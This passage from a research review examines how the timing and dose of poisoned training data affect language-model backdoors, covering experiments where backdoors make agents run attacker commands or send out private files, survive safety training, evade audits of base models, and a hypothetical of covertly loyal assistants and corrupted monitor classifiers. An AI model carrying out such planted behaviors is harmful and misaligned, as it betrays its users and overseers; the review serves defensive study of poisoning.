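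The evidence that 20 early poisoned examples are enough is therefore weak. The failure of 20 late ones is clearer and more relevant to critical periods. The learning rate was constant, so smaller updates late in training cannot explain it. Poisoning the model at the end also took fewer examples when the run contained 1,000 examples instead of 10,000, so ordinary fine-tuning seems to have made the model harder to poison, with more fine-tuning having a stronger effect. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation. This result looks more like a loss of plasticity than any of their others, but the loss was limited, since 100 poisoned examples overcame it.

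Poison worked best when the researchers mixed it evenly through the run. The main reason may be the number of updates it affected rather than its timing. Each batch held 32 examples, so a block of 20 poisoned examples and 20 refusals would fill little more than one batch. Scattered through a dataset of 10,000, the 20 poisoned examples would fall into nearly 20 different batches and affect many more updates. This explanation agrees with the effect of dense batches in pretraining. The number of updates doesn't confound the comparison between a block at the start and a block at the end, since both affect the same small number.

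When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning-rate multiplier for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success rose from 20 to 90. The Llama model also needed more poison at lower rates. Lowering the rate during training therefore weakens late poison in particular. If the rate falls linearly to zero over 10,000 examples, the model trains on a final block of 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals at an average of 1 percent of the starting rate. With such a schedule, poison at the end did little, while evenly mixed poison worked about as well as at a constant rate. The averaging formula for AdamW likewise gives very little weight to the last steps of such a schedule.

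The checkpoint test on Pythia showed no comparable effect of the learning rate. Batches made up entirely of poison may have been so potent that the step size made little difference, which would be another reason to treat that test as coarse.

### Clean data that strengthens poison

The number of poisoned examples does not always predict the result. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes cases in which poison has almost no effect until the researchers add clean data. Several of the paper's experiments rely on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from the output of another copy of itself, even when that output is unrelated to the trait.

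In one experiment, researchers told a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. Every request included the same first name, which served as the trigger, and none of the lists contained any German. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the unaltered model had written for users with other names or no name. A model trained on the mixture answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that contained the trigger name and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps had no effect, so longer training was not the cause. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced a rate of German answers of at most 4 percent.

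The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained models on 600 examples in which the answer was an obsolete name for an American bird. After this training, at most 10 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 examples that used modern bird names and lacked the trigger raised the figure for Qwen3-8B to 71.9 percent when the trigger was present. The effect still required a minimum amount of poison. In Gemma-3-4b-it, reducing the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 while keeping the total the same lowered the rate from 77.3 to 7.7 percent.

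Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every training example contains both the trigger and the task, such as writing a list of numbers, either could account for the planted trait. The regression attributes the trait mainly to the task, so the trait does not appear in unrelated conversation. Clean examples of the same task without the trait rule out the task as the explanation and leave the trigger. Unrelated instructions alone did not produce the effect, because they do not show the task without the trait.

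These experiments did not vary the order of the data, but the explanation suggests that poison should be more effective in a training phase that also contains many clean examples of the same kind, as fine-tuning on a narrow task does. The Llama experiments included this sort of contrasting data in the form of refusals, but moved it together with the poison, so they could not show what happens when it comes much earlier or later than the poison. The finding also matters for data audits, because a developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it alone could find nothing, even though the same dataset would plant a backdoor when mixed with the rest of the training data.

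### A rising dose in genome models

Models trained on DNA predict the next part of a genetic sequence in much the same way as language models predict text. Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, planted backdoors in such models that made them produce a meaningless repeated sequence after a trigger. Their software can spread the poison evenly over training or add it at a rising rate. They report no comparison between the two, and their estimates of the necessary dose come from the rising schedule. Under this schedule, the number of poisoned sequences that the model has seen by a fraction f of training is

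P(f) = N·f²

where N is the total for the run, so a quarter of the poison arrives in the first half of training and three quarters in the second.

The researchers trained a model with 100 million weights for 10,000 steps and tested it every 1,000. Each step used 288 sequences, from which one can work out how many poisoned ones the model had seen:

| Training step | Poisoned share so far | Poisoned sequences so far | Triggered prompts that produced the planted output |
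|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35% | about 1,000 | none |
| 2,000 | 0.69% | about 4,000 | 54% |
| 3,000 | 1.04% | about 9,000 | 96% |
| 4,000 | 1.39% | about 16,000 | 100% |

Koilakos and colleagues describe this as a threshold of about 1 percent. The numbers fit a threshold of several thousand sequences equally well, because the share, the count and the amount of training all rose together. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, for example, the share and the amount of training doubled while the count quadrupled. A single run with a rising dose cannot separate their effects.

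On either reading, the backdoor took far more poison than the 250 documents that were enough in language models. Koilakos and colleagues attribute this to DNA's four-letter alphabet, because each token carries little information and the model needs many repetitions to tell the trigger from similar sequences. In a second model, with 800 million weights, one of three triggers failed because it ended in a DNA sequence common in the ordinary data. Clean data can therefore interfere with a backdoor when it contains part of the trigger.

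The researchers acknowledge that concentrating poison toward the end of training favors the attack, because little clean training follows, and that an even or early schedule might require more poison. This bias was already present when the backdoor took hold at step 3,000, since more than half of the poison used by then had arrived in the previous thousand steps. Their thresholds are therefore best read as minimum doses for recent poison.

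### Early and late rounds in federated learning

Timing is easier to vary in federated learning, where an experimenter can choose the rounds in which malicious devices take part. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes simulations with 50 devices, typically including five malicious ones. Training ran for 200 rounds, and five of the 50 devices trained the shared model in each round. The malicious devices mislabeled every image of one class, such as labeling dogs as cats. The researchers then measured how many images of that class the final model still recognized.

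When the malicious devices took part only before round 75, the model recovered quickly and usually ended up recognizing the targeted class about as well as a model trained without poison. In a few runs on CIFAR-10, recovery took an extra 50 to 100 rounds. When they took part only from round 75 onward, recognition of the targeted class rose and fell sharply, depending on how many of them the server selected. The last rounds mattered most. If the final round included at least one malicious device, the share of targeted-class images the model recognized was on average 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, than if it included none. With five malicious devices among 50 and five selected at random, the chance that the final round includes at least one malicious device is about 42 percent.

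The late attack did more lasting harm only because training ended before the honest devices could repair the damage, not because the model was especially easy to damage at that stage. The attack's effect disappeared quickly when a round contained fewer malicious devices.

*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* tested more active malicious devices, with a 60 to 90 percent chance that a given update came from one of them. The effect of poison in the first 120 of 200 rounds again faded during later clean training. Poison in the last 60 rounds did more damage to the finished model, despite lasting only half as long. But an attack that began too close to the end also failed, because it needed several rounds to take effect. Once established, the damage could last for 30 to 50 rounds. The model was therefore most vulnerable late in training, but not only in the last few rounds.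 The re-evaluation curves of language models show a similar pattern for a different reason, as they rise at the end because the learning rate falls.

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, backdoors inserted late in training also lasted longer, but the attacker manipulated the model updates directly as well as the data.

These results are compatible with the lasting harm that Yan and colleagues found from scarce early data. Wrong labels leave the underlying features usable, as permuted labels did in Achille and colleagues' image networks, whereas scarce data may produce poorer features.

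In every clean round, the honest devices also directly corrected the wrong labels by supplying correctly labeled images of the targeted class. The simulations with mislabeled images are therefore a better guide to poison without a trigger than to backdoors in language models, which would probably last longer than the effects of mislabeling introduced equally early.

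## Whether planted backdoors survive later training

Most people use an assistant or agent that has been through post-training, so a backdoor planted in an earlier phase can harm them only if it survives that stage. Researchers have planted backdoors during pretraining, continued pretraining and fine-tuning, then trained the models further on clean data. The backdoor almost disappeared in some experiments and became stronger in others.

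### Sleeper agents

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to behave well until a trigger appeared. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. Another group responded to a fixed marker. Code written after a trigger contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

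Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that elicit bad behavior and train the model against them. None reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models recognize the trigger more exactly, so prompts that merely resembled it were less likely to expose the bad behavior. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against the backdoors, especially in smaller models.

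These results do not show what poisoned pretraining data would do. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors entirely after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Safety training then started from a model that had just learned the bad behavior thoroughly. Someone who plants documents on the web has much less control. The documents make up a tiny share of the corpus, clean text surrounds and follows them, and their author doesn't know what format the finished assistant will use. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that safety training may fail to remove a strong backdoor, but not whether poisoned pretraining data can produce one that strong.

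### Poison throughout pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, using the OLMo architecture in five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion weights. Poison made up 0.1 percent of the tokens and appeared at random positions. They then applied supervised fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety, followed by preference training on the same datasets. They counted an attack as persistent if the finished model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

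The poison had four different aims:

| Aim | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100 percent of triggered answers |
| Reveal the text of the prompt | Yes | More text revealed than by a handwritten attack on clean models, except in the smallest model |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
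| Favor one product or false fact | No | A consistent bias toward the chosen answer |

The gibberish backdoor also survived at much lower poisoning rates. Results with 0.01 percent of tokens poisoned were similar to those at 0.1 percent, and the effect was still clear at 0.001 percent, or about a million tokens. Without the trigger, the models' answers were as coherent as those of clean models.

The bias toward products and false facts is the most similar of the four to the slanted kettle recommendations, since anyone who asks about the subject may encounter it. The heavy dose, about a million tokens or more for each comparison, probably helped it survive. The measure of success probably helped too, because the researchers checked whether the model gave the favored answer a higher probability than the alternative, which can detect a bias too slight to appear in every conversation. Still,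 general instruction data rarely discusses which of two printers is more reliable, so post-training included little that would correct the bias.

The backdoor for harmful requests may have failed because the model never learned it during pretraining, rather than because safety training removed it. Souly and colleagues observe that a base model will ordinarily continue a harmful request with harmful text. The trigger therefore makes no difference to the answer during pretraining, so training does little to link the trigger to harmful answers. Safety training later teaches the model to refuse such requests, and the model has never learned to make an exception when the trigger is present. Clarke and colleagues' experiments support this explanation, because models learned some of their backdoors only when the training data also showed the same task without the trigger or the planted behavior.

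The trigger still affected these models, often making their answers incoherent, which the safety classifier didn't count as harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to respond to the trigger with a coherent harmful answer. If so, a more capable model might learn the backdoor they failed to plant. Their training runs covered only about 5 percent of the full OLMo dataset.

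A much longer run shows that some pretraining backdoors can last at least until the end of pretraining. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models deliberately trained with two harmless backdoors that switch the output from English to French or German. Each backdoor used 25,600 poisoned samples, and the models saw each sample only once. The paper reports that the backdoors still worked after training on trillions of tokens. The samples were spread over the whole corpus, so some arrived late, and the result does not show how long the effect of the early ones lasted.

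### Later data that contradicts the backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small amount of suitable data can largely remove a backdoor. Their models had learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the researchers fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. They call this "simulated alignment", in which German represents harmful output.

In Pythia-6.9B, whose backdoor came from resumed pretraining, 2,000 corrective examples reduced the attack success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions from a general dataset of 52,000 examples. The researchers also poisoned two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning, one with 90 poisoned examples among 10,000 and the other with 180. About 100 corrective examples brought the success rate below 30 percent, but even 1,000 did not eliminate the backdoor.

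The two models differed in size, amount of poisoned data and training method, so the comparison does not show that pretraining backdoors are easier to remove. Souly and colleagues also suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusts only a small number of weights, which could make a backdoor planted through it unusually fragile.

More importantly, the corrective data directly opposed the planted behavior. The researchers knew that the backdoor produced German, so they trained the model to answer in English even when German would have been natural. A developer who does not know what a backdoor does cannot design data like this. Ordinary safety training also directly opposes some behaviors, such as compliance with harmful requests, but it does little to oppose others, such as an agent sending a file to the wrong address.

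Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) compare clean and contradictory data more clearly in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, with behaviors such as switching languages, writing only in capitals or repeating a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on web text in which 1 percent of the samples contained its trigger followed by an ordinary continuation. About 200 such samples out of 20,480 were usually enough to remove it. In a control run on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, 20 steps of the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors intact.

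Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In the Llama model, training against the German trigger also disabled the French one and vice versa, but the backdoors that produced a fixed sentence survived nearly all training that didn't target them directly. Bouger and colleagues measured how each removal changed the activity of the model's internal components, and found that removing one backdoor tended to suppress a second when the changes were nearly the same as those from removing the second directly.

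The researchers also tested backdoors planted at different training stages. They took the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, which already had two language backdoors from pretraining, and added others through continued pretraining. Removing an added backdoor that forced lowercase text weakened both older ones, and removing either older one weakened the lowercase one. A short phase of later training can therefore weaken a backdoor from pretraining. The pretraining backdoors seemed to need a less exact match to disappear, but they also differed from the later ones in behavior and dose, so the training stage may not be the reason.

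Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, hoping this would also disable unknown ones. But all of their triggers consisted of three uncommon words, and they acknowledge that the models may have learned only to ignore strings of that form. An attacker's trigger might look quite different, in which case the method might not disable it.

### Backdoors that emerge after fine-tuning

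Hu and colleagues found that clean post-training strengthened a backdoor planted in pretraining, which was meant to make the model run a command of the attacker's choosing. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of which was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, through supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, a round of preference training on safety data, and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks.

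They compared two kinds of trigger. An ordinary trigger is text that could occur naturally on the victim's own machine, while a rare trigger is an unusual string that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. These are the average percentages of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the planted command, for the more effective of two poison designs:

| Trigger | Model size (weights) | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
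|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Rare | 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

The backdoor was barely visible in most of the base models and emerged after fine-tuning. The largest model averaged 30.2 percent after pretraining, but two of its three training runs were below 5 percent and the third was at 85 percent. After fine-tuning, all three were above 80 percent. An auditor who tested the base models would have missed most of these backdoors, even if they knew the trigger. A better approach would be to briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on clean data, in the format the finished agent will use, and then test that copy.

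Success rates were lower per attempt. At the largest size, they averaged 50.9 percent with the ordinary trigger and 1.8 percent with the rare one. If every prompt had had the same 1.8 percent chance on each attempt, about 44 percent of prompts would have produced at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 10.5 percent did. The rare trigger must therefore have worked repeatedly on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

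Part of the gap between the triggers may come from the test prompts. With the ordinary trigger, users asked the agent to set something up, and running a script is a natural response to that. With the rare trigger, they asked for unrelated tasks, and the researchers deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything, so the planted command suited these requests much less. Clean models never produced the command on either set of prompts, so the poison was the cause, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from the trigger and how much from the request.

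It also mattered whether the poison stated the association in prose or demonstrated it in sample conversations. With the ordinary trigger, the prose design reached 92.7 percent in the largest model, while the conversation design reached only 3.2 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that sample conversations teach a habit of responding, which the many clean conversations in post-training overwrite. Prose may instead teach the model something it treats as a fact, which post-training does not correct. They did not test this explanation directly, but it agrees with the other evidence that training that contradicts a backdoor removes it more effectively than unrelated training does.

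The attack was much weaker with fewer poisoned documents. In single runs with the rare trigger at the largest model size, about 500,000 poisoned documents gave a final success rate of 20.0 percent over 32 attempts, 50,000 gave 0.8 percent and 2,500 gave 1.4 percent. The last two rates are too close to rank. A few hundred documents can make a base model of any tested size produce gibberish, but this backdoor was still very weak with ten times as many. Hu and colleagues left midtraining out of their pipeline and say nobody knows whether poison would persist differently there.

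### Fine-tuning a model that already has a backdoor

Many developers start from a model that somebody else trained. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if that model already contains a backdoor. The attacker in this study controls the training procedure as well as the data, so its results provide little evidence about how an outsider could insert poisoned data. But the study does follow a backdoor planted late in training through a realistic sequence of clean training.

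The researchers fine-tuned three coding models to produce a command that sends a private file to an outsider when a trigger appeared in the code they were reading. They then fine-tuned the models on records of agents successfully fixing software, and then used reinforcement learning on similar tasks. Immediately after the backdoor was planted, all three models produced the command on every triggered test prompt. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, the rate was 8 percent in the 3-billion-weight model, 20 percent in the 7-billion-weight model and 7 percent in the 30-billion-weight model. Further fine-tuning on the same data weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model but did not eliminate it.

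Reinforcement learning then changed the three rates little, to 7, 20 and 8 percent. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the conversation, the largest model's rate rose from 6 to 12 percent, though with 100 test prompts this could be chance. Zhan and colleagues also describe an earlier study of agents in which reinforcement learning improved performance on clean tasks and left the backdoor essentially unchanged. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards the model for completing ordinary tasks. If no task contains the trigger, the planted behavior never occurs and so is never penalized.

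To explain why some backdoors survive fine-tuning better, Zhan and colleagues consider a single step of clean training. The backdoor has its own loss, which is low when the model gives the planted response a high probability. After one step, that loss is approximately

L_b(θ′) ≈ L_b(θ) − η · G_b · G_c

where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step, η is the learning rate, G_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and G_c the gradient of the clean training loss. The product of the two gradients is positive if they point in broadly similar directions. A step that improves clean performance then strengthens the backdoor as well. If the product is negative, the step weakens it. In all three models, the original backdoor started with a negative product.

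The equation suggests that a backdoor's survival depends on how strong it is at the start and how well it fits with later training. To check this, the researchers made variants of one model that differed mainly in one of the two properties. With fit held roughly constant, the backdoors that started weakest still worked 23 percent of the time after fine-tuning, and those that started strongest worked up to 95 percent of the time. Variants with a better fit also tended to survive better. When the researchers gave the 7-billion-weight model's backdoor both properties, it still worked 76 percent of the time after the whole sequence, compared with 20 percent for the original. The equation approximates only one step, and the gradients change during training, so it explains a tendency but cannot predict the final rate.

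Two backdoors can have the same attack success rate but differ in strength in this sense. If one produces the planted response with a probability of 99.99 percent and the other with 99.9999 percent, both will probably succeed on all of 100 test prompts, but the first has a loss 100 times as high. This may be why backdoors that look equally successful when poisoning stops can fade at different speeds, as they did in Souly and colleagues' clean pretraining runs.

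In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Cui, Han and colleagues tracked backdoors through two rounds of fine-tuning on clean data. They planted the backdoors in three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, while training the models to judge whether a film review was positive. The first clean round used the same task, and the second used programming and mathematics.

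A simple backdoor mostly faded. In a Llama model with about a billion weights, its success rate fell from 87 percent to 4 percent after the first round and 2 percent after the second. A backdoor designed to fit with the clean task kept a success rate of 99 or 100 percent through both rounds in all three models. The order of the rounds made almost no difference.

Training meant to prevent forgetting also preserved this second kind of backdoor. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest of the three models on programming and mathematics alone, its accuracy on film reviews dropped to 81 percent and the backdoor's success rate to 67 percent. When they mixed in clean film reviews to preserve the original skill, accuracy recovered to 88 percent and the backdoor's success rate to 100 percent. Developers often mix older data into later phases for the same reason. Even if that data contains no poison,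 it could help a backdoor survive if the backdoor depends on an ability the data exercises.

### Model size and the kind of behavior

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models keep backdoors better. Hubinger and colleagues found that they do for backdoors planted by fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues found the same for pretraining poison in every setting they tested. They suggest that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through post-training. But in Zhan and colleagues' main test, the middle-sized model kept the most of its original backdoor, and the largest finished only one percentage point above the smallest. In Cui and colleagues' study, the simple backdoor still worked 70 percent of the time in the smallest model after the first clean round but disappeared from the largest, where it had started out weaker. Of Zhang and colleagues' four attacks, only the one that revealed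 prompts was clearly more effective in larger models.

In the pretraining experiments, the larger models also had much less training text per weight. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 25 tokens per weight for the largest and 167 for the smallest, so less text competed for each unit of the larger models' capacity. Production models are far larger than 4 billion weights, but many also train on far more text per weight, so extending the trend to them requires an assumption about whether size or text per weight matters.

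The kind of behavior a backdoor triggers probably explains more of the disagreement between studies. Gibberish is easy to learn and unlike anything in post-training data, so clean examples don't address it. Safety training directly targets compliance with harmful requests. A switch to German disappeared under training designed to oppose it, but it might survive post-training on data written almost entirely in English. Running a command can't appear as a behavior until the model learns to run commands. A single survival rate for all backdoors would hide these differences, and a developer who showed that post-training removes one kind would have learned little about the others.

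### Poison that prepares the way for more poison

Even if poisoned pretraining data doesn't produce a working backdoor, it might make later poisoning easier by teaching the model relevant ideas. Suppose an attacker wants an assistant to covertly favor a particular organization's interests. Pretraining text about the organization's aims, and about how a loyal agent would serve them, would not by itself make the model loyal. But an attacker with access to the fine-tuning data might then need fewer poisoned examples, and each could look more innocent because it would only have to evoke ideas the model had already learned.

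An auditor who inspected the two datasets separately could then find nothing alarming in either. Companies also often build an assistant and the classifiers that monitor its output from the same base model, so the knowledge from a single poisoned corpus could make both easier to corrupt.

Two experiments make parts of this argument plausible. Hu and colleagues' base models had learned an association, but most of them hardly expressed it until fine-tuning gave them a way to act on it. Clarke and colleagues found that some of their poison stayed dormant until they added clean data. In both cases, however, the original poison contained the whole backdoor, so neither experiment shows that general knowledge from pretraining reduces the amount of poison needed later.

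The effect may also be small. Ordinary web text already describes well-known organizations and loyal agents at length, so extra documents might add little. The attacker would also need access to both pretraining and fine-tuning data, and someone who can alter fine-tuning data may not need to prepare the model in pretraining, because a few dozen to a hundred poisoned fine-tuning examples can plant a backdoor. Preparation would be most useful to an attacker whose fine-tuning examples had to pass close inspection. Researchers could measure the effect by pretraining two models, one with the preparatory text and one without, and then poisoning the fine-tuning of both. They could compare how many poisoned examples each model required and how many of those a data filter caught.

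### The same backdoor, early and late

None of these studies planted the same backdoor early and late in training at the same dose and then put both models through the same post-training. Comparing results from different studies is a poor substitute, because nearly everything else changes along with the stage:

| Study | Stage of planting | Dose | Planted behavior | Later training | Final success rate |
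|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Throughout pretraining | 0.1% of tokens | Gibberish | General supervised and preference training | Up to 100% |
| Hu and colleagues, largest model | Throughout pretraining | 0.1% of tokens | Running a command | Agent training in three stages | 50.9% or 1.8% per attempt, depending on trigger |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Resumed pretraining | Concentrated batches | Switch to German | Data opposing the behavior | Near 0% |
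| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuning | 90 or 180 examples | Switch to German | Data opposing the behavior | Below 30% |
| Zhan and colleagues, original backdoors | Fine-tuning | 2,345 triggered examples | Sending out a file | Agent training in two stages | 7–20% |

Backdoors planted throughout pretraining have the highest rates. Early poisoning could explain this, but so could the amount of poison (about 100 million tokens), the presence of some of it near the end of pretraining, and the lack of any post-training data written to oppose the planted behavior.

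Souly and colleagues' test on three Pythia checkpoints came closest to a matched comparison, but it measured only how easily each checkpoint learned the backdoor. A direct test of survival could use Hu and colleagues' pipeline and confine the poison to the first, middle or last tenth of pretraining, while keeping the number of poisoned documents and the learning rate schedule fixed. A fourth group of models could receive the poison in midtraining. Pretraining Hu and colleagues' largest model took four and a half days on 16 high-end graphics processors, and the three stages of post-training took about 17 hours on at most eight. Several runs for each position would be expensive for a university laboratory, but cheap compared with training a commercial model.

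## When data about safety and AI conduct has most effect

Several groups have compared the effects of adding data early and late in training, a comparison that is missing for backdoors. The data they used has no trigger and shifts a model's general conduct, and developers use it openly to make models safer. The experiments show how the data's effect depends on when developers add it, which is also relevant to poison meant to make an assistant behave worse in ordinary use.

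### Documents about well-behaved and misbehaving AI

Pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI, from research papers to novels about murderous computers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether such descriptions affect a model's own conduct. They used other models to generate roughly 15 million documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI faces a dilemma and chooses either the responsible action or the harmful one.

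They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. They added documents of one kind throughout, only in midtraining (the last 9 percent of base-model training), or only in a short continued-pretraining phase afterwards (the last 1 percent). Every model then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The main test had 2,671 questions, each with one responsible and one harmful option, about the same scenarios as the documents. These are the percentages of harmful choices:

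| Documents added | When | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Well-behaved AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Well-behaved AI | Continued pretraining only | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Misbehaving AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Misbehaving AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2 | 44.6 |
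| Misbehaving AI | Continued pretraining only | 0.5 billion | 73.5 | 45.7 |

Adding documents late in training changed the base models' behavior most, in both directions, with about a tenth of the synthetic data. After post-training, positive documents worked slightly better when spread throughout training than when added last. But the two methods were practically equal, at 9.3 and 9.4 percent harmful choices, when the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. In another set of models, trained on text from which the team had removed most other discussion of AI, adding the documents last worked better without that prompt, with 11.9 percent harmful choices compared with 15.6 percent.

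Adding documents in midtraining worked less well than adding the same amount in continued pretraining, but timing may not be the reason. The documents made up about 1 percent of the midtraining mix, spread over roughly 12,000 steps, and half of the continued-pretraining mix, spread over roughly 240 steps. The learning rate also rose again for the final phase.

Negative documents left the post-trained model about 10 points worse than the baseline when they were added only in midtraining, but 8 points better when they were added throughout training. Both models received the same negative documents in midtraining, but the better one had also received 5 billion tokens of them earlier. That model's rate of harmful choices had already begun to fall in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of negative documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation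 for this.

The test itself may contribute to the odd result. A model that guessed would choose the harmful option half the time, which is close to the baseline's 44.7 percent. The baseline was also the most prone to favor an answer because of its position. A model trained on millions of dilemmas may understand the questions better, and so respond more to post-training. But guessing cannot explain the 73.5 percent. Each condition was trained only once, and the published error bars cover eight variations of the prompt, not differences between runs, so they cannot show whether the odd result would recur.

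The effects lasted through some further training. After training on another 729 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, the post-trained models made harmful choices about as often as before. But fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or dangerous sports recommendations made all four main models broadly misaligned, including the one trained on positive documents throughout.

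### Safety data that starts later

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they introduced safety data. This data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals and, in one version, a special tag inside harmful passages. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, adding the safety data from the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or never. Until then, the models trained only on text that a filter had judged safe.

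The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, which picks each token from the ten most likely, the base models that first received the package 20 or 60 percent of the way through training were the safest, and the model that never received it was the least safe. SafeBeam, the other method, considers several possible continuations at once and discards those most likely to lead to the harmful tag. It worked best when the package was present from the start, perhaps because the model then had the most time to learn what the tag meant.

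The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which can erode safety training even though the data is harmless. After this, starting at about 20 percent gave the best results with ordinary sampling, while the earliest start was still best with SafeBeam. The researchers also attacked the models with text optimized to defeat their refusals. With SafeBeam, starting at 20 or 60 percent gave better protection than the earliest start, while the starting point made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling.

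This experiment confounds timing with dose, because starting earlier also means more safety data. The safety data was in the training mix for 600 billion tokens in the first group, 480 billion in the second and 240 billion in the third. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this problem but conclude that timing matters too, because more safety data did not consistently produce safer models. That doesn't follow if a moderate dose works best, since a start at 20 or 60 percent might then produce the safest models by supplying the right amount. The variation measured under ordinary sampling also comes from drawing several answers from the same model, so it doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ.

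### Separating time from dose

A later experiment controls the dose much better. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, used another model to write short first-person reflections on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, judging each document against a written set of principles. They trained one 3-billion-weight model on these reflections from the start of its 500 billion tokens, and another only in midtraining. The late model's midtraining data repeated the annotated documents, but only as context for the reflections, so both models were trained to predict exactly the same set of tokens.

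After identical fine-tuning, the model that had received the reflections from the start chose the harmful option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often and scored 14 points higher on a difficult test of the written principles. In models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, these advantages were only about 4 and 7 points. But adding the reflections only in midtraining was at least as effective against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. So the best time to add the reflections depended on the behavior, even with the dose held fixed.

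The reflections continued throughout training in the "early" model, so the comparison does not show that the beginning of training is a critical period. Longer exposure, or exposure at more stages of learning, could explain the advantage equally well. Minder and colleagues also found that the early model made better choices in the dilemmas only when the fine-tuning conversations had the same reflective style as the pretraining data. They trained one model per condition, so the apparent growth of the effect with scale is based on very few runs.

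An early start mattered much more in Minder and colleagues' study than in Tice and colleagues', where adding documents at the very end worked nearly as well as including them throughout. The form of the data or the later fine-tuning may matter more to this difference than how closely the test resembles the documents. Minder and colleagues used dilemmas that their data did not target, while Tice and colleagues tested scenarios that their documents covered. But Tice and colleagues also had a set of questions with no matching documents, and the gap there was small too, at 9.6 percent for documents throughout and 12.6 percent for documents added last.

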